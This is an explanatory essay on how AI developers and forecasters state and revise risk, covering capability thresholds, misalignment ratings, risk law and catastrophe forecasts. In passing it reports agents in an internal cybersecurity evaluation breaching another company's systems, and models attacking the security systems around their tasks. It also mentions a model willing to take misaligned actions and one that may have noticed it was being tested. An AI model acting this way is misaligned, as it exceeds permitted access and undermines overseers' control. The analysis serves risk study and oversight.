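OpenAI's policy on severe risks, the Preparedness Framework, has two thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI stated that GPT-5.2-Codex, a model for programming, did not reach High in cybersecurity. In February, the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) said that, as a precaution, OpenAI was treating the next version as High, although it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level.

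OpenAI defines a model as High in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks. It could do this by automating either whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and use of important security flaws. OpenAI looked at past incidents that caused severe harm and found that each had required three skills: finding advanced flaws, running an attack from start to finish, and working consistently. It tests each skill with one benchmark, and GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three.

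OpenAI says a model must pass all three tests to be rated High, but that passing them isn't sufficient because the tests are easier than real attacks. The practice network, for example, has no defenders who might notice an intruder. A failed test therefore rules out a High rating, but passing all three doesn't establish one, which explains why OpenAI could deny that one model was High and then say only that it couldn't rule it out for the next. This reasoning assumes that future attacks will need the same skills as past ones, and that a failed test reflects the model's ability rather than weak elicitation.

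Given the scores, the contrast between the two findings looks too sharp. The models did equally well on hacking puzzles. OpenAI had found GPT-5.2-Codex insufficiently consistent, but it scored 87% on the consistency benchmark, against 90% for GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so the gap amounts to about three of the 102 runs. If the runs were independent, a score of around 90% would typically vary by about three points by chance. It is hard to see how that benchmark alone could rule out the ability for one model but not the other. The models may have differed more clearly on the practice network.

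OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a stronger claim than the company did. Fortune (2026) reported him saying that GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to hit "high" for cybersecurity on the framework. If later tests had shown that the model was below High, his claim would have been false, but the system card's would still have been true.

### What "cannot rule out" leaves open

The phrase "we cannot rule it out" covers a very wide range of probabilities. Suppose a developer considers an ability ruled out once its probability falls below 5%. In the earlier example of a system that might be able to break into a company's network, the estimate was 7.3% after a clean result and 77.8% after a positive one, so the developer could use the phrase in both cases. If there is also a one-in-two chance that a system with the ability would underperform on every test, the estimate never falls below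 about 11%, so the developer could never rule the ability out by running more tests of the same kind.

A 5% cut-off can still be sensible. If leaving out needed safeguards is 19 times as bad as applying unnecessary ones, a developer should apply safeguards whenever the probability of the ability is above 5%. But a developer that had run no tests could also truthfully say that it couldn't rule the ability out, so readers who want to know how worried to be need the test results, or at least a rough probability.

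"Cannot rule out" works much like "might" in the story about Joe and Boston. If OpenAI had shown a month later that GPT-5.3-Codex was far below High, it should have stopped saying that it couldn't rule High out, but it wouldn't have had to call its February statement false.

### How GPT-6 Astra became Critical

In August 2026 OpenAI had the same uncertainty about its higher threshold, Critical. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if, without human intervention, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every level of severity in many well-defended critical systems. It also counts as Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a general goal. OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, that it couldn't rule out this level for Astra, a model it hadn't yet released. It had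 reached that conclusion the night before, based on a few days of internal evaluations and expert views. The announcement gave no scores.

OpenAI paused any internal work with Astra that didn't meet its new security requirements. On 18 August, OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had "determined" Astra models "may have" a critical level of ability. The word "may" means this was still a claim about the evidence, although "determined" makes it sound like a finding about the model. It was no stronger than the claim of 7 August.

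On 1 September, OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it now believed Astra met the Critical threshold, and described the evidence it had gathered since the first announcement. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can develop attacks from known security flaws. A model might do well on this test because its training data described the flaws, so OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on it than OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that nobody had reported before.

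Experts also tested Astra on a web browser and an operating system, both well defended. It found unknown flaws in both and turned them into working attacks. These results are much stronger evidence of ability than the perfect score. A model without the ability could score well on known flaws through memorization, but that wouldn't help it find flaws nobody had published, so the likelihood ratio for these results is far higher.

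The evidence still doesn't prove that Astra meets the whole definition, which requires success against "many" systems. OpenAI inferred this from a small number of targets, which is reasonable if the targets were typical. OpenAI also qualified its finding, saying that Astra has the ability "with the right tools and access". The published results come from a version with special access for security work, and the ordinary version has tighter restrictions. Saying that Astra can do this describes the system, but the description is incomplete without the version and the tools.

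The statement of 7 August was right given the evidence OpenAI had then, and the later tests gave the company no reason to retract it. If OpenAI found that its experts had given Astra the answers, it would have to retract the statement of 1 September, but it could still stand by the August statement unless that had relied on the same faulty tests.

News coverage turned the finding about ability into one about risk. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) said OpenAI had determined that Astra represents a "critical" cybersecurity risk. But in the same announcement, OpenAI said that Astra's safeguards reduced the risk of severe harm enough for it to release the model. The two findings are consistent, because a system can have a dangerous ability that people have little opportunity to misuse. In its framework, OpenAI assesses the likelihood of severe harm separately,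 taking safeguards into account.

### "Low" and "very low"

Anthropic publishes ratings that are directly about risk, including one for *misalignment*, which here means a model acting against the intentions of the people responsible for it, with catastrophic results. In a 2025 pilot report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic concluded that the risk from such actions was "very low, but not completely negligible". It said it had relied largely on evidence up to 20 August, when it sent a draft to reviewers. Readers therefore know which evidence the rating is relative to, as a contextualist would want.

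Other ratings are conditional on the state of the world rather than on anyone's evidence. Anthropic (2026) wrote in May that the catastrophic risks from releasing Claude Opus 4.8 "remain low given our current mitigations", meaning its safeguards. If a safeguard stopped working and nobody noticed, the rating would no longer apply to the model people were using, even though Anthropic's evidence hadn't changed.

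The labels are also coarse, so a risk can rise without changing its label, while a smaller rise near a boundary could change it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 rates the misalignment risk as very low, though higher than for earlier Sonnet models. Anthropic used similar wording about another model, which had shown a willingness to take misaligned actions to complete difficult tasks.

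In the summer of 2026, Anthropic changed its misalignment ratings twice, for unrelated reasons. On 25 June, Anthropic (2026) revised the system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which are versions of one model with different safeguards. It changed the rating in the summary from "low" to "very low" to match the detailed assessment later in the document. The change corrected a clerical error and was not based on new evidence about the model.

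In August, Anthropic raised its risk rating from "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, explained that the company had become more uncertain after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations.

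So the stated reason was new evidence, not a new definition of "low". Outsiders can't easily confirm that the labels kept the same meaning, because a word without a probability attached can change meaning. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 relied on a comparison with Fable 5, which Anthropic had rated "very low". Claude Opus 5.5 was rated "low" when it came out in late September, but Anthropic had already raised its general rating by then, so the difference between the two Opus cards doesn't show that the newer model is more dangerous.

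*Probing the Improbable* gives a formula in which greater doubt about an assessment can raise the overall probability of a catastrophe, even without evidence that the model itself is more dangerous than previously thought. Suppose the probability is one in 100,000 if Anthropic's assessment is sound, and one in 1,000 if it isn't. If there is a 5% chance that the assessment is unsound, the overall probability is about one in 17,000. If the incidents raise that chance to 30%, the overall probability rises to about one in 3,300, roughly five times as high.

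An objectivist would describe the new rating as a better estimate of a risk that already existed. This is coherent but leaves open whether the July rating was true. For a contextualist, "very low" was true in July if Anthropic's evidence supported it then, which depends on what counts as Anthropic's evidence. Anadolu Agency reported that on 30 July, six days after the Opus 5 card, the company disclosed breaches of three outside organisations, and that the evaluations involved dated back to April. The people who wrote the card may not have known about the breaches. But if the company already held records that showed what had happened, it was like a landlord who hasn't read a report in his own drawer. "Very low" could then have been true given what the writers knew, but false given what the company could have found in its files.

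In the August report, Anthropic also retroactively worsened its rating for known chemical and biological weapons, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the report. The company had disclosed that it went eleven months without noticing a gap in its *classifiers*, the automated filters that screen for dangerous requests. If Anthropic based the earlier rating on the false assumption that the filters were working, the rating may have been correct relative to what the company believed it knew, but it was wrong on the semi-objective reading, which corrects a speaker's mistaken assumptions. Anthropic was therefore right to revise the rating for the past as well as for the future.

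Sometimes the dispute is about what the evidence supports. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development was very low. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the argument with access to some unpublished material. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* says that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. This doesn't mean that METR thought the risk was high. Similarly, a survey of 1990s houses can't support a low estimate for the householder's 1970s wall, but the wall may still be clean. Because METR had seen much of what Anthropic had seen, contextualism counts this as a real disagreement rather than two true claims about different evidence.

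By September, Anthropic rated the risk from automated AI research as low. It reasoned that Mythos 5.1 was well below the ability of Anthropic's own researchers, and said that METR's tests of the model had produced consistent findings. According to the blog post on the August report, Anthropic was less confident in this rating than before because models had reached the top of its best tests. When every new model scores near the maximum, a test can no longer measure how much better the newest one is.

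### Revised measurements

A measurement of ability can change without any change in the models. METR publishes *time horizons*, the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. In March 2026 it corrected a modelling assumption, which cut the figures for recent models by up to 20%. The old figures were therefore wrong when METR published them, and anyone who had used them to estimate a risk should have recalculated it, even if they had learned nothing else.

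METR's three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol differ because METR scored the model's runs in different ways. None is a correction of the others, so readers have to decide which scoring method suits their question. After getting new data, the UK's AI Security Institute changed its estimate of how quickly the length of cyber tasks that AI can complete is doubling. The earlier estimate may still have been a fair summary of the evidence at the time.

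OpenAI makes a similar scoring choice in its biological tests. When deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold, it counts refusals as successes so that a cautious model doesn't appear less capable than it is. On one test, GPT-5.2-Thinking refused or gave a deliberately limited answer 30% of the time, which made it look weaker than similar models. Counting refusals as successes probably overstates what such a model knows. This scoring is reasonable for a developer that wants to avoid missing a dangerous ability, but the score isn't a best estimate of that ability and shouldn't be used as one in a risk model.

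### After the incidents of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in an internal cybersecurity evaluation compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later said that, based on retrospective tests, it believed the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the incident. If so, the incident gives little reason to revise OpenAI's assessment of those products. But the claim doesn't show that OpenAI had correctly judged the risk of internal work such as this evaluation.

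On 18 August OpenAI acknowledged that its monitoring of that work had been limited. It had concentrated on internal use of its most advanced models and on its largest training runs, which it considered the most dangerous, and hadn't monitored every run in which a model could use tools. It then extended the monitoring. OpenAI didn't say whether its earlier choice had been a mistake or had been reasonable on the evidence it had. The answer matters for how far to trust the company's next assessment, because a mistake in weighing old evidence would cast doubt on its other judgements in a way that an unforeseeable event would not.

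OpenAI's 2025 framework left a gap in its coverage of development. It promised to evaluate the likelihood of severe harm "in the context of deployment". Once a model reached Critical, it also required safeguards sufficient to minimise the risk during development, regardless of release plans. The July incident, in which a model caused harm during testing, didn't involve Astra, the first model at that level, so it fell outside the part of the framework that dealt most directly with development. OpenAI has said it will revise the framework to cover training as well as release.

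OpenAI also built a new test from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that had gone wrong, in which models could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, attempted an attack in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI noted that these figures don't describe normal use. The difference between the models is large, but even with no attempts in 100 independent tests, Astra's true rate could be as high as about 3%. A test modelled on one incident is also more likely to detect a repeat of it than a new problem, and Astra may have detected that it was being tested.

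### Frameworks without probabilities

The developers' frameworks give little guidance on how to estimate probabilities. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2026) scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria drawn mostly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's 34%. No company stated how much risk it would accept as a combination of probability and severity, or explained how it would set such a limit.

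OpenAI, for example, counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, but Stelling and colleagues found it unclear what probability of such harm OpenAI would accept. One reader could take "the risk is sufficiently minimised" to mean one in a thousand a year, and another could take it to mean one in a million. If the harm didn't happen, both could think the company had been right, because the finding ruled out nothing that either could check.

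Most of the frameworks also include little monitoring of changes outside the company, such as changes in attackers' skills. Ten of the twelve scored 10% or less on this. But the probability of harm can rise even if a model stays the same, because more criminals learn to use it.

Some frameworks let a developer consider what its competitors do. Stelling and colleagues point out that Anthropic's policy allowed it to lower its required safeguards if another company released an equally dangerous model without them, because Anthropic would then add little further risk. The finding is then about the risk the developer adds, and a developer could correctly report that this risk has fallen in a year when the total risk has gone up.

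These criticisms apply to published promises, and Stelling and colleagues accept that a company may do more in private. They also assessed a version of Anthropic's policy that the company replaced in February 2026. But readers still can't tell from the published documents what probability "low" stands for.

### What the law requires

Ziosi and colleagues contrast two definitions of risk from standards bodies. A general standard on risk management defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, while a guide to safety standards defines it by the probability and severity of harm. The first definition makes risk depend on somebody's uncertainty. The second leaves open whether the probability is a chance, a frequency or the support given by some evidence.

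The EU's AI Act follows the second approach, defining risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, but it doesn't say whose evidence determines the probability. Developers can use the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the Act. Those who sign it send the EU's AI Office a report on each model that could pose a large-scale risk, explaining why they consider the risk acceptable. They must update the report when they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined their reasons.

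"Reasonable grounds" depend on the developer's own evidence, but as a reasonable person would assess it, much as Oberdiek argues for risk in general. A developer can't avoid the duty by ignoring evidence that would have convinced a reasonable person. The Code's examples of when to update include a serious incident involving the model or a similar one, a material change in how people use the model, and an improvement in evaluation methods. These cover both new evidence and the discovery that an old test was poor. Developers must also generally provide an updated report on their most capable models at least every six months.

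The duty to update a report concerns the reasons for accepting a risk. If Anthropic moved a rating from "very low" to "low" but still had good reasons to consider the risk acceptable, the new label wouldn't by itself require an update, though the incidents behind it might. Under the Code, developers who update a report should include a record of what changed and why. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies revised their frameworks without such records, which made it hard for outsiders to tell whether a company had learned something or weakened its promises.

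California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's model will materially contribute to a single incident, of certain kinds, that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than a billion dollars of damage. The word "foreseeable" again suggests that the risk is relative to the evidence a reasonable person in the developer's position would have. A danger that nobody could have anticipated wouldn't count, although an objectivist would say the risk existed.

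SB 53 mostly requires new documents when developers change their products or policies. Large developers must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new or substantially modified model. They must also review their frameworks at least once a year and explain any material change within 30 days. They must regularly send the state summaries of the risks from using models internally, and report serious incidents. But the law doesn't expressly require a developer to republish the assessment of an existing model just because new evidence has changed its conclusion.

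SB 53 also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. The law therefore separates whether a claim was false from whether the developer was at fault. Under contextualism, a developer that weighs its evidence properly and says "the risk is low" usually doesn't need the exception, because the statement was true. The exception matters more if the evidence included something false, such as a shared belief that a faulty filter was working. It would protect a developer that made the statement in good faith, but not one that repeated the old rating after finding the fault.

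## What does a probability of AI catastrophe mean, and how do forecasters revise it?

The claim "there's a 5% risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100" contains a number, unlike a developer's rating of "low", but it is still very hard to check. Nothing on that scale has happened before, so there is no frequency to count, and by 2100 there will be only one outcome to compare with the forecast. Nobody will be left to compare them if the catastrophe is human extinction. If no catastrophe has happened, that will fit an estimate of 1% or 20% nearly as well as one of 5%.

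Past harms from AI don't help much in estimating the probability of catastrophe. The blogger titotal notes in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that too few people have died because of AI to establish a good trend. Any trend would probably imply a tiny probability of extinction from today's AI, but the worry is about much more capable systems.

### What "5% by 2100" could mean

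If risk is objective chance, the 5% describes the world's current tendency to end up in a catastrophe. Physicists can measure a radium atom's tendency to decay because they have many radium atoms to observe. But there is only one history of AI, and much of it depends on decisions that companies and governments haven't made yet. If the world is deterministic, the chance is already 0 or 1, so 5% is wrong.

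On the modal account, the risk is high if little about the world would have to change for a catastrophe to happen, for example if one stolen model would be enough. This account doesn't give percentages, so someone could consider the risk high and also put the probability at one in a thousand. On the normic account, the risk depends on whether a catastrophe would need a special explanation. People who expect very capable AI to escape human control by default think it wouldn't, while people who expect engineers to fix problems as they arise think it would.

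A contextualist takes "the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 is 5%" to mean that the evidence supports a catastrophe by then to degree 0.05. Many people who give such figures are reporting only their credence, or how confident they are, as when someone says "My p(doom) is 5%", using a nickname for the probability of an AI catastrophe. A survey with a median of 5% also reports credences, which are a guide to what the evidence supports only if the respondents weigh evidence well.

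Two informed people's estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe can differ tenfold even if they disagree only moderately about each step leading to it. Suppose a catastrophe requires six things, including that people build AI systems able to plan and act on their own, that these systems are hard to control, and that people use them anyway. One person gives each step a probability of 60%, assuming the earlier ones have happened, and the other gives each step 40%. Their overall estimates are 0.6⁶, or about 4.7%, and 0.4⁶, or about 0.4%, so the first is more than eleven times the second.

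People also start from different priors. Someone who sees AI as another powerful technology will start from the record of earlier technologies, none of which wiped out humanity, while someone who sees it as a new and more capable kind of agent may start from what has happened to animals that got in humanity's way. Both estimates can be right relative to their own priors, unless one prior is more reasonable than the other.

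Uncertainty about the steps makes a single figure harder to interpret. Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, gives a headline estimate of about 1.6% for a catastrophe caused by out-of-control AI, but prefers to say that we probably live in a world where the risk is below 3%. Someone can think the risk is probably low and still have a sizeable overall estimate. Suppose she is 80% confident that AI is easy to control, and puts the probability of catastrophe at 0.1% if it is easy to control and 25% if it is hard. Her overall probability is 0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 25%, or about 5.1%.

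She could say the risk is probably tiny, meaning the risk given how controllable AI actually is, which she doesn't yet know. She could also say the risk is 5%, meaning the risk given her present evidence. If she has to act before finding that out, she needs the 5% figure, just as the rescuers in the miners case had to average over both shafts.

### Are the numbers too unreliable for policy?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (AI as Normal Technology, 2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments shouldn't rely on such estimates. Their first argument is about political legitimacy. A government that restricts what people may do, for example by limiting the open release of AI models, owes them an explanation, and a probability alone doesn't provide one. If a forecaster announced an 80% probability of aliens landing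 within ten years, people would ask for the evidence before acting.

A forecaster could justify a probability by counting how often something happened in a reference class of similar past cases, as car insurers do. For AI catastrophe, people have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor think we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. They admit that no event has a single correct reference class, but they think extinction from AI is much further from any precedent than the political events forecasters usually predict.

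Astronomers can estimate how often a very large asteroid hits because they have seen thousands of small impacts and know how the frequency of impacts falls with size. Forecasters have no comparable theory of technological progress and government from which to calculate the probability of AI catastrophe. They rely on personal judgement instead, and their estimates vary by a factor of a hundred or more.

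Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a good track record makes a forecaster reliable on AI catastrophe, because skill at predicting elections may not extend to it and ordinary scoring hardly penalises people who overestimate rare events. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one of them never reports less than 1%. Telling them apart by their overall scores would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another.

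Those numbers are so large because the two forecasters differ on only one event in a hundred. Checking only the events that the second forecaster put at 1% would be much quicker. Out of 2,000 such events, about 10 would happen instead of the 20 she predicted, and luck would produce a shortfall that large only about one time in a hundred. Detecting that someone says 10% when the truth is 1% is easier still, and 100 forecasts would usually be enough. But nobody has even 100 settled forecasts about catastrophes, so it is still unclear whether forecasting skill carries over to them.

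Narayanan and Kapoor also give reasons to expect estimates to be too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about catastrophes are more likely to take up forecasting. One common scoring rule gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who assigns zero probability to something that then happens, so it may be prudent for forecasters to report the upper end of their range. Small errors matter because, with billions of lives at risk, even a 1% estimate could seem to justify stopping AI development.

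Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk. In a comment on the essay at the newsletter AI Snake Oil (since renamed), Aryeh Englander replied that if forecasts are so unreliable, it is hard to see how they can be confident of that. They recommend policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, and Englander asks whether policies shouldn't also help if the risk is high.

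Englander is right that a lack of good evidence for a risk doesn't show that the risk is low. If the householder found out that her survey was worthless, she would have no basis for saying 30%, but she wouldn't have shown that her wall was safe. Narayanan and Kapoor answer in a footnote that the burden of proof lies with those who want to restrict people's freedom. That is a political principle, and it has no bearing on how large the risk is. On the contractualist view, someone who thinks that unrestricted development endangers her could demand a justification too.

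Another commenter points out that an overall probability already includes whatever people will do to prevent the catastrophe. If astronomers found a large asteroid heading for Earth and everyone was sure that engineers would deflect it, the probability of a collision would be close to zero, but cancelling the deflection for that reason would be absurd. A government therefore needs to know how the probability would differ between policies, which "5% by 2100" doesn't show.

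In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, who studies forecasting, says forecasts shouldn't be the only approach to such problems, but that people who make decisions about complex topics rely on them anyway, often without stating them. An official who rejects every estimate and leaves AI unregulated acts as though the risk were low enough to accept. Stating a number at least lets others see that assumption and argue with it.

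Forecasters can describe the risk of AI catastrophe without giving a single probability. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, accepts that experts' guesses may be the best evidence available, but recommends additional tools for expressing uncertainty without probabilities. A range such as "between 0.1% and 20%" is also more honest than "5%" if the evidence doesn't support anything more exact. A range that wide won't settle a close decision, but it is enough to reject a policy that makes sense only if the risk is zero.

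### Writing the scenarios first

Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) point out in *Dark Speculation* that analysts need to identify the harms advanced AI could cause before they can estimate a probability, and that many of these harms are ones nobody has thought of. Regulators assessing a new drug, by contrast, know roughly what could go wrong, such as liver damage, and need to find out how often it happens. Analysts also tend to expect only the kinds of disaster that have happened before, which Carpenter and colleagues call the Lucretius problem.

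They propose that one group write detailed stories of possible catastrophes, and that insurance underwriters then estimate how probable each story is and how much damage it would do. Decision-makers combine the results, and the process starts again. They base this on an exercise that the US government sets for insurers under its terrorism insurance programme. One year, insurers had to estimate their losses from a radioactive car bomb at a particular street corner in Atlanta, given the time of day, the wind and the size of the area affected.

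In the simplest version of the mathematics, the total loss up to time *t* is:

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + ... + Z_N(t)

N(t) is the number of catastrophes that have happened by time t, and each Z is the loss from one of them. If the size of the losses doesn't depend on how often they happen, the expected yearly loss is the yearly rate of catastrophes times the average loss. Suppose the underwriters think one scenario would happen once in 200 years and cost $40 billion, and another once in 1,000 years and cost $500 billion. The first adds $200 million to the expected yearly loss, and the second, though rarer, adds $500 million.

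Carpenter and colleagues divide catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined but that haven't happened, and those that nobody has imagined. An estimate based only on past events leaves out the last two groups. Writing scenarios turns some unimagined catastrophes into imagined ones, which underwriters can put numbers on. It can also lower an estimate, because an underwriter who works through a frightening story step by step may find several steps implausible. The scenario writers and underwriters need to work independently, because someone who has spent weeks on a story may overestimate its probability.

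Touzet and colleagues also hold that both estimates and scenarios are needed, because an estimate alone can't cover the whole risk and people can't weigh risks against benefits using only scenarios. Detailed scenarios address part of Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint, because they come with reasons that the public can examine. But the underwriters have no more past cases to count than other forecasters do, so their probabilities are still judgements.

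Adding detail also makes a story less probable. A bomb at one particular street corner in Atlanta is far less probable than a bomb somewhere in the city. The underwriters therefore have to decide what range of similar events each story represents. They also need an allowance for catastrophes that nobody has thought of yet. If they expect every new round of stories to raise the total, their present total is too low.

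### Do forecasters change their minds?

From June to October 2022, 169 forecasters took part in a tournament on risks to humanity. According to an account that Williams wrote with its organiser, the Forecasting Research Institute, 89 of them were *superforecasters*, people with an excellent record in earlier forecasting contests. The participants discussed their estimates for months and had a financial incentive to persuade one another. Narayanan and Kapoor report these estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction by 2100:

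| Group | Lower quarter | Median | Upper quarter |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to 0% | 0.38% | 1% |

The organisers reported that few participants changed their minds. By the end, participants had heard much of one another's evidence, so a contextualist can't explain the gap between the groups by saying that each was right relative to what it knew. Either at least one group misjudged the evidence or the groups started from different priors. Months before the tournament, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk because feedback on accuracy comes so slowly. The organisers partly addressed this by rewarding people for predicting one another's forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that in any repeat of the tournament, people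 will start from the published medians.

The Institute then brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. The worried group put the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. After weeks of discussion, neither group had moved much towards the other. The participants looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their estimates. One of the best was whether METR or a similar evaluator would find that an AI system could copy itself, gain resources and avoid being shut down. But they expected the answer to narrow the gap of about 20 percentage points by only about one point.

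The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 is relevant to that question but doesn't settle it. Breaking into another company during a test is only part of what the question describes, and a system could do that without being able to survive on its own or resist a shutdown. The worried group would presumably say they expected such an incident, while sceptics could say that people noticed it and responded.

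The small expected movement suggests that the two groups disagree mainly about things that no evaluation before 2030 will show. Narayanan and Kapoor report that the follow-up study traced many of the disagreements to worldview differences that go beyond AI. In a related project, *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters and produced 75 questions whose answers would significantly change the interviewees' estimates. They rated each question by how informative its answer would be about whether AI will cause human extinction. Such lists are useful because people have to say in advance what would change their minds, as the AI developer did when it wrote down its likelihoods before running a test.

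In a 2021 report, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith estimated the risk of a catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5%. He got this figure by multiplying the probabilities of six steps, which he put at 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%. In May 2022 he added a note saying that his estimate had risen to over 10%. He didn't give new probabilities for the six steps, so readers couldn't tell whether he had learned something new or had decided he had misjudged the old evidence.

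People often expect to become much more worried about AI once powerful systems are in front of them. In a 2023 essay on predictable updating, Carlsmith argued that if they think this later worry will be justified, they should be more worried already. He wrote that recent language models had made the risk feel more real to him, although his own forecasts had implied that such systems were coming.

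His argument allows an estimate to rise a long way. Someone whose estimate is 5% may later reach 50%, but she can't consistently give this a probability of more than 10%. If she gave it 20%, those cases alone would bring the average of her possible later estimates to at least 10%, when it should equal her current 5%. By the same reasoning, she can give a probability of up to 50% to reaching 10%. Carlsmith's estimate roughly doubled, a change that even a perfectly consistent forecaster might well make.

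### The forecasts about biological risk

Forecasts of nearer, better-defined dangers show more clearly how people respond to evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a 2025 survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters. Participants estimated the probability of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028, then estimated it again on the assumption that AI had reached certain levels of ability by early 2026.

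One of these assumptions involved the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about why experiments go wrong and how to fix them. The median expert put the yearly risk at 0.3%, but at 1.5% if an AI system matched the best of five teams of virologists on the test. The generalists gave similar answers. Most participants thought AI wouldn't match the top team until after 2030. The Institute then worked with SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, and found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025.

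The two figures are consistent only if the experts thought an early success improbable, because a forecaster's 0.3% has to be the average of her estimates with and without early success, weighted by how likely she thinks each case is. If she gave early success a probability of 10%, her estimate without it would have to be about 0.17%. She couldn't give it more than 20%, because 20% of 1.5% is already 0.3%. Medians don't have to obey this rule exactly, since the median forecaster can be a different person for each question, but the experts' late dates fit well with a low probability of early success.

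The experts learned both that o3 had succeeded and that it had done so earlier than they expected. If they had learned only that it succeeded, the rule of conditioning would have required them to move to 1.5% immediately. But the early timing has two possible explanations. AI may be advancing faster than they thought, which would justify a higher estimate. Or the test may be easier for AI than they thought, and a worse guide to what AI can help someone do in a laboratory, in which case the 1.5% estimate was based on a mistake about the test. An expert who considered only the first explanation when giving that estimate should now settle on less than 1.5%.

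A later survey suggests that people revised their estimates by less than that. After August 2025, when it had already published the result for o3, the Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists a similar question about 2028. Parry, Williams and colleagues report a median of 0.3% in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, even though the question now also covered outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage. The respondents were not necessarily the same people as before, so the survey doesn't prove that anyone was inconsistent, but it gives no sign that the estimate rose fivefold once the condition came true.

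The participants may also have expected more protection. In the first study, the median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. The estimate fell to 0.4% if companies also kept their models closed and protected them against misuse, and governments required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. A forecaster who expected such measures could have kept an estimate close to 0.3% after hearing about o3.

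### The laboratory trial

A test of troubleshooting questions doesn't show whether a beginner could carry out the work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this in a randomised trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on tasks like those involved in making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless substitute. Of the 153, 77 could use leading AI models and the internet, and the other 76 could use only the internet. The developers' safety filters were switched off.

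The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI succeeded and so did five without it. Before the results came out, Parry and colleagues had asked their 77 forecasters to predict them:

| | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---:|---:|
| Virologists' median prediction | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters' median prediction | 8% | 16% |
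| All forecasters' median prediction | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The forecasters overestimated both the beginners and the AI. Both errors matter for the risk, because a beginner who can't do the work with the internet alone is less dangerous, however much AI helps.

The trial had too few successes to rule out a large effect of AI in either direction. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the rate to about a quarter or more than doubled it. When Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also got further through the individual steps. For example, 68.8% of them succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, though this difference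 could be due to chance.

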